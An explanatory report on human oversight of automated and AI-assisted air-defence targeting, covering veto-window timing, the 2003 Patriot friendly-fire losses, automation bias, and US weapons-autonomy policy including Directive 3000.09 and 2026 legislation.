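The guarantee does not cover the chance of surviving the attack. Chen and colleagues give a similar rule for stopping every threat by a deadline, but they also construct cases where the rule's chance of success is a vanishingly small fraction of the best achievable chance. All these results assume that shots succeed independently, that no new threats arrive and that the defence correctly sees which threats it has stopped.

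Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, prove a limit on the average time needed to stop a swarm. With A attackers and a smaller number D of defending drones, the limit after the first detection is:

*expected decision rounds ≤ (A − D) ÷ (Θ × D) + (1 + ln D) ÷ Θ*

Θ is the share of possible engagements that the defenders carry out, multiplied by the minimum chance that each succeeds. With ten attackers, six defenders and a Θ of 0.155, a value from the team's simulations, the limit is about 22 rounds. The proof assumes that the defenders can keep trying for as long as necessary, but an attacker may reach the protected site first.

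Good assignment of defenders to attackers helps, but it cannot make up for poor sensing. In 5,000 simulated attacks with perfect sensing, the defenders intercepted 99.9% of attackers, but with uncertain sensing they intercepted 85.6%. If each of ten attackers independently has an 85.6% chance of being stopped, the defence stops all ten in only about 21% of attacks. This is close to the result of a separate test, in which the defence stopped every attacker in 23 of 100 runs. When Pandey and Muniraj replaced the assignment method with a simpler one that picks the best available match each time, the defence stopped every attacker in only 7 of 100 runs.

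### Better scores and the authority to act

All of these results come from simulations and mathematical models. The simulated attackers followed fixed paths or set movement patterns, so the tests do not show how the software would perform against an opponent who learned how it chooses targets. The designers chose the hit probabilities, which may be wrong for real equipment. Every object in the scenarios was hostile, so none of the studies could measure how often a plan would send a defender against a friendly or civilian aircraft.

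Factories have more practical experience with learned planning. Liu and colleagues found four cases of learned scheduling systems in regular use, including one at Lenovo that covers 43 production lines in four plants. Planners there review the schedules and can change them.

Even so, Liu and colleagues conclude that better model performance does not by itself justify giving a system more authority to release decisions. A model's computing time leaves out the time needed to check and repair its plan. If the model sets some choices before a solver runs, the solver's guarantee covers only the remaining choices. A fallback is useful only if it can produce an acceptable plan early enough for a person or program to check it before the deadline. In one system they reviewed, the fallback never ran during testing, so the tests provide no evidence that it works.

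Liu and colleagues' review found no evidence that jointly covers how much a system releases automatically, how serious its errors are, how much the checks cover and how well it can recover. The review therefore doesn't show that systems with more authority cause more harm. Liu and colleagues propose that automatic release is more worthwhile when errors are less serious and when checks and recovery are better. Air defence is a difficult case by that standard because a mistaken strike, unlike a bad factory schedule, can't be undone.

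## What a person can decide in the time available

Many defensive systems keep a person between the software's recommendation and the weapon. That person has to notice the recommendation, understand what the object is, decide whether to allow the engagement, and press a button or give an order. Each step takes time, and an operator who is still identifying the object when the interceptor launches has had no say in the decision.

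Under veto, the time available runs from the machine's announcement to the last moment when a person can stop the action. This veto window can extend beyond launch. Operators of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can abort an interceptor in flight (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). If the ship in the earlier example could abort its interceptor until two seconds before impact, the eight-second flight would add six seconds to the window.

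### Why ten seconds is too short for an eight-second task

A veto works only if nearly every review finishes inside the window:

*share of vetoes that come too late = share of reviews that take longer than the window*

Suppose half of all reviews take less than eight seconds and some take much longer, as is usual for human response times. The table uses a lognormal distribution, a common model for such times, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithm of the time. The average review then takes 9.1 seconds.

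| Veto window | Vetoes that come too late |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 83% |
| 8 s | 50% |
| 10 s | 33% |
| 15 s | 10% |
| 20 s | 3% |
| 26 s | 1% |

If a designer allows ten seconds for a veto, which is longer than the average veto takes, a third of vetoes still come too late. Reducing the late vetoes to 1% requires allowing more than three times the median veto time.

Operators probably take longest to review the cases where a veto matters most, because an ambiguous object takes longer to understand and a classifier is also more likely to misclassify it. Engineers should therefore time operators on wrong recommendations, since a typical mix would be mostly easy, correct ones. If 300 such trials produce no late veto, engineers can be about 95% confident that the true share of late vetoes is below 1%.

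The ship had about 14 seconds to decide about the faster object, and the more accurate of the two classifiers described earlier needed about nine of them. That would leave a person about five seconds, and 83% of vetoes would come too late. For the slower object, 56 seconds would remain, enough for almost anyone if there is only one object to review.

Changing from veto to consent protects friendly aircraft from slow reviews, but it doesn't make the reviews faster. The ship may be hit while the machine waits for consent from an operator who needs 20 seconds instead of ten.

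### Seven objects a minute

The number of objects matters as much as the time for each one:

*objects one operator can examine = time available ÷ time per object, rounded down*

At eight seconds per object, one operator can examine seven objects in 60 seconds. If 20 objects arrive together, 13 go unexamined. A machine that engages unless the operator vetoes will engage those 13, while one that needs the operator's consent will let them through. In the ship example, one operator could examine eight of the slower objects or one of the faster ones.

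The queueing model used earlier for tracking computers also gives a rough estimate of the delay when objects queue for an operator's decision. An operator who needs eight seconds per object on average can handle 7.5 objects a minute. The average time from arrival to decision is 13 seconds if three objects arrive per minute, 40 seconds if six arrive, and two minutes if seven arrive. An operator can also keep the queue short by checking each object less carefully, which makes the reviews much less useful even though the delays look acceptable.

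Software can put the most doubtful objects first, so that the operator's seven reviews are spent where they are most useful. But if the classifier mislabels an unfamiliar aircraft with high confidence, the software will put that aircraft near the bottom of the list, among the 13 objects that nobody examines. The sorting step therefore needs the same scrutiny as the classifier.

### Patriot in 2003

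During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. The losses are evidence about the job that remains for the crew when a machine classifies objects and prepares to fire. They are not evidence about learned components, because the firing logic dates from long before modern machine learning.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He describes a semi-automatic mode, in which operators must consent to an engagement, and an automatic mode, in which they can veto one. The developers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and a nuclear attack would have justified taking large risks. Patriot operates lower, among friendly jets and airliners, and its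 automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. Crews needed that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning against routine use of the automatic mode, and the laboratory published a version in 2005 as *The Human Side of Automation*. By his account, the Army instead reduced its crews' training and experience.

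The first loss came on the night of 22 March 2003 (23 March local time). A Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions and that the battery was allowed to fire on in self-defence. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the equipment had appeared to the crew to be working normally.

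Caplin described the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles as "wide classification criteria" (The Register, 2004). Wide criteria catch more missiles, but they also cause more aircraft to be classified as missiles. FlightGlobal lists the criteria among the key factors in the British report, along with the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The battery was also working alone, so the crew had little outside information with which to challenge the classification.

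After the Tornado loss, some units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, so commanders had improvised a form of human consent. The second loss happened under this arrangement in April, after radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected meeting point, found no missile, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

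Accounts of this second case differ on whether the system misclassified the jet. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it mistook the jet for a ballistic missile, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, describes the case the same way. In Hawley's later account, the system did not misclassify the jet; there was a false missile track and an aircraft nearby. If the later account is right, checking the jet's identity more carefully would not have helped, because nobody was considering the jet. The crew would have needed another sensor to show that there was no missile.

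In a third incident, a US fighter crew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had tracked the fighter by mistake and that the fighter bombed the battery's radar.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortcomings. Mode 4, the version of IFF then in use, had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was also largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. The board considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It estimated that Patriot had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even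 an error rate of one in a million would probably have produced a few mistakes.

The board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements against missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. But two of the eleven engagements by US units (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

Time pressure was part of the problem. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Defense Science Board's public summary gives no such figure. Extra time helps only if the operator can use it to get different information, and even with a minute, the crew would have had few ways to check the track's missile label or its lack of an IFF reply.

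Hawley puts much of the blame on decisions made years earlier. The Army's inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking. It also recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the interceptor after launch, which Hawley considered unfair hindsight. He writes that in both cases the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

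After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, stopped batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was a strict consent rule, but ballistic missiles often arrive before a distant headquarters can answer. Hawley thinks the change effectively took Patriot out of combat. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

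The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which makes the system wait for an operator's explicit consent. It is much clearer than using launcher standby for the same purpose, but it can't ensure that the operator understands the situation. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

A person can make the same kind of mistake without an automatic firing mode. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes decided to shoot down an Iranian airliner. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's data showed it climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses both Vincennes and the Patriot losses as cases in which flaws in software development and procurement contributed to an accident. Leaving the decision to a person is a weak safeguard if the display makes the correct information hard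 to find under stress.

### When the machine answers first

Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues found two effects of this bias. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than participants who monitored the instruments without an aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

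In a more recent controlled study of programming, cited in Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Missile operators face a very different task with far less time, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Lower quality combined with higher confidence is still worrying for a safeguard that depends on a person noticing when something is wrong.

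A simple formula shows how much is at stake:

*errors that get past both = machine's error rate × share of those errors the person misses*

Suppose the machine wrongly labels 1% of harmless aircraft as hostile, and an operator who judges the evidence without seeing the label would miss 10% of those errors. Together they would wrongly treat one harmless aircraft in 1,000 as hostile. If seeing the label first makes the operator miss 60% of the errors, the rate rises to six in 1,000. The operator is just as skilled, but their judgement now depends on the machine's.

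Ghanem proposes measuring this dependence by comparing two miss rates:

*coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the machine's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted independently*

A ratio of 1 means the checker fails independently of the machine, and a higher ratio means the two tend to fail together. Ghanem developed the measure for AI systems that write and test software, but it also applies to a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view. The measure shows why approval records are poor evidence of oversight. If recommendations are right 99% of the time, an operator who approves them all without looking is right just as often.

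One remedy is to show the evidence first and the machine's label only after the operator has recorded a judgement. This restores some independence, but the operator then has to review every object fully instead of quickly confirming a label, which might be possible with 65 seconds and three objects but isn't with 14 seconds and 20 objects.

Long quiet periods make the problem worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's investigation, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance. Operators who mostly watch a system also lose practice at controlling it, notice abnormal situations later and take longer to step in. Hawley expects drivers who have to take over from a self-driving car to have the same problems.

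The US Congress heard these concerns on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took evidence from five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The experiments and the Patriot losses support that view.

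### The case for a five-second delay

ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the delay when operations required it, and systems that intercept incoming munitions would be exempt. Current US policy requires appropriate human judgment but sets no minimum time for it.

ARI chose five seconds because it falls between limits found in two kinds of research. Studies of drivers taking over from automated cars suggest that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their awareness improves considerably up to about seven. Studies of combat identification found that position updates about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse.

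The evidence for the lower limit is useful but indirect, because it comes from drivers. A driver looking up from a phone sees a familiar kind of scene through the windscreen, whereas a missile operator has to interpret symbols for objects that nobody can see. The upper limit depends mainly on how old the displayed positions are, rather than on how long the operator deliberates. Old positions mislead people, but a display can keep updating while the operator thinks, so a ten-second delay before firing need not mean relying on ten-second-old information.

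A five-second delay would also fail the veto-window test in the example above, where only 17% of reviews finish that quickly. ARI presents the delay as a minimum and accepts that it would not by itself have prevented the Tornado loss. The delay would still rule out designs in which the recommendation and the authorisation arrive together.

The exemption for incoming munitions is a bigger problem. They are exempt because they arrive too fast to allow a delay, but the exemption depends on the system's own classification of what is a munition. The rule therefore protects only aircraft that the system has classified as aircraft. Patriot had reported a missile in both of the 2003 losses, so both engagements could have qualified for the exemption. An exemption based on measured speed and distance would depend less on classification, although the false track would probably have met that condition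 too.

Delays also have military drawbacks. ARI acknowledges that a five-second minimum could be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed. In the ship example, the faster object would travel another 4.5 km in those five seconds. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that US forces must assume that autonomous systems will hunt them (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

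ARI replies that fast US systems already leave time for supervision. Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, lets people override its pairing of weapons with targets, and ARI puts the time for supervision in such systems in the low single digits of seconds. This shows that a weapon can be effective despite a short delay, but not that people can use the delay, because two or three seconds is at or below the limit that ARI takes from the driving studies.

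The harm done by a delay also depends on what the defender would otherwise do with the time. In the earlier drone example, five seconds of deliberation would not delay the response, because the drone needs 54 seconds to come within range of the jammer. The tempo argument is strong when the defender could fire immediately and early shots matter, but much weaker when the weapon has to wait anyway.

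### Slower machines and more operators

A minimum delay helps little when there are many objects. If a machine recommends 20 engagements at once, all 20 five-second delays run at the same time, and the operator has five seconds to review them all. Pacing instead spaces out the recommendations. At one every eight seconds, an operator could examine each in turn, but 20 would take 160 seconds, far longer than the ship has. In the drone example, the 54 seconds would be enough for six drones.

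Pacing works for slow objects in small numbers. Against a large attack, it has the same effect as a smaller defence, because weapons go unused while recommendations wait for a decision. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that attacks with many ballistic missiles require a high level of automation. Operators who intervene too much in such an attack could be overwhelmed, and he considers both too little and too much trust in the machine to be failures.

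Adding operators increases capacity without slowing the machine. Three operators could examine 20 objects in 60 seconds if they divided the work perfectly. If all 20 objects were of the faster kind, each operator would have time to examine only one, so 20 operators would be needed. Dividing the work also takes time, and two operators may examine the same object while nobody examines another.

Assigning two people to the same object can catch more mistakes, but only if they judge independently. If each misses 10% of errors, two independent reviewers together miss 1%, but two people looking at the same wrong label on the same display may together miss nearly 10%. A second reviewer would therefore be more useful working from a different radar than from the same display.

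Experienced operators are scarce. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, and that the Army's personnel system tends to move them before then. Adding inexperienced operators would lengthen both the average review and the slowest ones.

### Approving limits before the attack

When there is no time to review each engagement, a person can decide in advance which engagements the machine may carry out. A commander might approve automatic fire only against one type of object, in one area, for the next 30 minutes. The commander can spend ten minutes on that decision, consult others, look at flight plans and ask what could go wrong. If 20 objects then arrive, the machine may fire on those within the limits without further approval.

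| Limit | What the commander decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the machine may engage | A friendly aircraft strays into the area |
| Time | When permission ends | Conditions change before then |
| Target type | Which objects it may engage | The classifier assigns the wrong type |

Patriot's self-defence rules worked in much this way. Batteries had advance approval to engage anti-radiation missiles, and the Tornado was lost because the system defined such missiles too broadly. Advance approval is therefore only as reliable as the measurements used to check each limit. Limits on place and time are easier to check than limits on target type, because sensors measure an object's position almost directly and a clock can end the permission. The Defense Science Board recommended one such limit, safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

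Even a well-measured limit can fail if the track is false, as in the F/A-18 case. A fourth limit could require confirmation from a second sensor, and a fifth could cap the number of engagements before the machine needs approval again. The cap would give the crew a chance to prevent a second mistake, though not the first. Both limits take time or reduce capacity during a large attack, so the commander would have to weigh them against its likely size.

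*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader theory of decisions made in advance. It argues that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage them in detail. It proposes shifting the human role from control to command as machines become more capable. It bases this on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

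Mission command fits the work of a commander facing 20 incoming objects better than a requirement to approve every shot. But it relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order and notice when the order no longer fits the situation. A human officer ordered to shoot down missiles may hesitate when a "missile" follows the usual route back to a friendly base. A learned component will do so only if its developers have trained or programmed it to, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines as only partly able to meet several of the principles. The commander therefore has to give a machine many explicit limits that a human subordinate would understand without being told.

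Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, raises the same issue on a much larger scale. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in its command-and-control system. General Michael Guetlein, who manages the programme, said on 14 September 2026 that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said the first large tests were meant to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026).

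In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support the programme but object that Guetlein's description leaves out who decides that the threat has accelerated. They also ask which engagements the system would then refuse, and what would happen if an opponent learned how to trigger the change. They want the government to write these rules and rehearse them long before anyone needs them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without anyone approving it.

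The Israeli example shows that advance rules can work at machine speed. But the rules for firing need stronger evidence than the rules for sounding a siren, because a false engagement may kill someone, while a false warning sends people to shelters. Another of Gopalaswamy and Dant's cases is a better argument for deciding early. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but couldn't establish their intent, and nobody had the authority to act. The defenders had more than two weeks, so faster decisions about individual drones would not have solved the problem.

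Switching from firing with human consent to firing automatically is a human decision with its own deadline. If a commander needs two minutes to approve the switch and an attack leaves 14 seconds to respond, the switch must happen before the attack. Switching early gives the defence time to respond but exposes friendly aircraft to automatic fire for longer.

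## What weapons policy requires of human authority

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs when a US military weapon may choose its own targets. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*). The policy sorts weapons by who selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and decide when to fire. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator intervention once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that people can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon that fires only if an operator consents is therefore generally semi-autonomous, and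 one that fires unless an operator vetoes it is operator-supervised. A weapon's category does not depend on whether its software is learned or handwritten.

A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and not a general class, such as one model of aircraft. A commander who, before an attack, permits automatic fire at any missile in one area for the next 30 minutes has chosen a class of object, and the machine selects the targets. Under the directive, the weapon is autonomous for those 30 minutes, however carefully the commander set the limits.

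The definitions can overlap, because "semi-autonomous" depends on what a weapon's designers intend it to do and "autonomous" on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. For official review, a weapon with any intended autonomous mode counts as autonomous, even if crews usually run it in a semi-autonomous one. Patriot has both modes, so it would count as autonomous.

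### Duties without numbers

The directive requires designers of both kinds of weapon to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators whenever the weapon uses force. It doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Since the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, the judgement can come well before the engagement, when a commander decides where and when to switch the weapon on.

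The directive does not require a person to approve each shot or guarantee a minimum time for deciding. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

Displays and controls must show operators which actions they have to perform and which ones the system will perform. Operators also need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Confusion about such matters contributed to the second Patriot loss in 2003.

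Testing must be realistic and allow for an enemy who adapts. If a weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Later changes need further tests to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features. The armed service that owns the weapon must also monitor its operating environment for changes that call for more testing, which amounts to watching for distribution shift.

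None of these duties comes with a maximum error rate or latency. The directive requires failures to be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and it explicitly rejects minimizing risk by never firing. Each programme must therefore decide and justify what is acceptable. If an engagement can't stay within the time and area the commander intended, the directive requires the weapon to break off or request operator input. For a ship under attack, breaking off may be the more dangerous choice, so designers need to know how often that rule would apply.

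Autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the forces start using them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use. Among other things, they check the provision for human judgement, the testing, the risks to anyone who isn't a target, and the legal review.

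The deputy secretary of defense can waive this procedure in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of the policy, did not let the waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every such weapon. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

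A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The directive doesn't define how large a change is substantial, which makes the rule hard to apply to learned components. Retraining a classifier on last month's recordings may change thousands of its answers without changing any code. It is unclear whether that requires a new review with three signatures or only more testing.

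### The exception for fast and large attacks

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a place or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive too fast, or with too many objects at once, for the usual procedure. The 2012 and 2023 versions define it differently:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
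|---|---|---|
| What the weapon may defend | Installations and platforms with people on them | The same, and also deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Where the weapon may be | At the installation or on board the platform | Also elsewhere, connected by a network |
| What it may target | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning military equipment |
| Must the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack? | Yes | Yes for crewed sites and platforms; no such condition for uncrewed vehicles |

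Since the 2023 changes, this exception has extended to weapons far from what they defend, and for uncrewed vessels it no longer depends on time pressure. Breaking Defense quotes Horowitz as calling the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", which fairly describes most of the text but not this exception. The Pentagon made the changes because it has to renew, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

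Letting a machine choose targets normally requires three senior officials to agree twice. The exception applies when crewed ships or bases face an attack that leaves no time for an operator to choose targets. The machine can then be authorised through the ordinary process for buying weapons, and officials only have to document that the intended use falls within the exception. The duties on testing, legal review and human judgement still apply.

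The directive doesn't define "time-critical" in seconds or "saturation" as a number of objects. In the earlier ship example, an attack by the faster object, which leaves 14 seconds to decide, would surely qualify, as would 20 objects arriving together. A single slower object that leaves 65 seconds is harder to classify, because a person could often select it in time.

The exception also depends on the weapon's intended use, not on how much time the crew has on a given day. A battery may wait in automatic mode for weeks among friendly aircraft and still qualify, because its purpose is to stop fast attacks. Patriot batteries were in roughly this position in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles. A commander can limit how long the weapon stays in that mode, but the directive sets no maximum.

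Replacing "anything except people" with "materiel" creates another uncertainty. A missile is clearly equipment, and so is a fighter jet, but the jet has a crew. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of materiel and adds no rule for crewed aircraft, even though both Patriot losses were crewed aircraft.

### Three placements under the 2023 text

Below, I apply the definitions to the learned components from the previous sections. I split the recommender into two cases because an officer can approve either a list of targets or a type of target.

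| Placement | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A learned classifier labels tracks, and an operator reviews them and selects targets | Semi-autonomous | No, unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode |
| A learned recommender lists 20 particular tracks, and an officer approves them all at once | Semi-autonomous | No, on the same condition |
| An officer approves a type of target in advance, and the recommender's later plans go straight to the weapons | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exception applies |
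| A learned selector fires unless an operator vetoes | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes, unless an exception applies |

The current definition of target selection makes the classifier a less clear case than it seems. In 2012, target selection was the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which is plainly a decision. In 2023 it became the "identification" of a target "for engagement". Classifiers identify things, and a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets. The distinction between identifying potential targets and selecting them works as long as the operator actually decides what to do with the classifier's label. If standing orders require the crew to fire at everything the classifier labels hostile, the label determines what they fire at, yet the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because a person presses the button.

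Approving targets in bulk gives the machine more freedom than its category suggests. Suppose an operator selects one swarm of 50 drones. The swarm is arguably a discrete group, so the operator has selected all 50. A network like the one Palmas trained could then make 40 target choices a second for its four weapons, and under the directive this would count as ranking targets that a person had already selected.

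When a group of targets changes after approval, it is less clear whether the operator has selected each one. In Just Security's example, a commander approves a drone attack on a specific tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before launch, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The same problem arises in air defence, but over a shorter time. If two tracks swap objects after approval, the weapon may fire at something nobody selected, while its records show an approved track number. If a fifty-first drone joins an approved swarm of fifty, the operator has not selected it unless "the swarm" means whatever is flying in it at the time.

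The selector under veto is clearly autonomous, but it is unclear when its supervision is good enough. Operators must be able to stop engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. In the ship example, 83% of vetoes against the faster object would come too late. The weapon may still qualify if stopping a second mistaken shot is enough, but not if shooting down one friendly jet is already unacceptable. Supervision is therefore least likely to be adequate in the fastest attacks, which best justify the exception, because operators have less time to stop the weapon.

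### A rewrite due by 3 September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to do so and requires a review every year after that. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.)

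It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The Pentagon appears not to have announced a new version by early December, but it could have issued one without publicity. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to the policy, though it may no longer be in force.

The memorandum gives few clues about what the new version should contain. It mainly aims to speed up the use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires rigorous testing and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition doesn't require the correction to come before an irreversible act, so a crew that can stop only the second missile might satisfy it too. The memorandum doesn't mention the exception for local defence or set a required level of human judgement.

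### The Senate's version

Congress began work on its own rules in the same month. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, links senators' interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

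The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review into law. It would also require designs that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a phrase that O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, trace to a provision from Senator Mark Kelly. According to Liang, weapons covered by the draft would need:

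- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an engagement
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

The draft would also ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and have the Pentagon assess whether AI erodes essential military skills.

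The records could help most with the placements discussed here. An approval log shows only that someone pressed a button, but a record of the evidence and logic behind each recommendation would let investigators see what that person was approving. Records of near misses would also reveal a bad classifier sooner, because near misses are far more common than shootdowns. However, none of the duties Liang lists sets a minimum time for a decision. The Pentagon's operational test office, which would oversee much of the testing, also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

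The committee's draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The shorter House version told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive and left the details to the department. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called on Congress to include robust safeguards in the final bill.

On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated from the two versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, which often must be stopped in large numbers and in little time. The text was then still a bill. The human-control duties above come from the Senate committee's June draft,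 and negotiators may have changed or dropped them.

### Is the command software a weapon?

Suppose a learned selector on a server ashore chooses a track and sends a firing order to a ship's launcher, which fires at whatever track the order specifies. Neither the server nor the launcher is an autonomous weapon on its own, because the server can't fire and the launcher doesn't select targets, but together they select and engage targets without a person.

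In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should close this gap by changing its definition of an autonomous weapon. They say officials still picture a drone or a munition, while the decisions are moving into the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike. They propose that the term should cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or the software that commands one. Otherwise, the software that makes the lethal decision would not be subject to the testing and accountability that apply to the munition.

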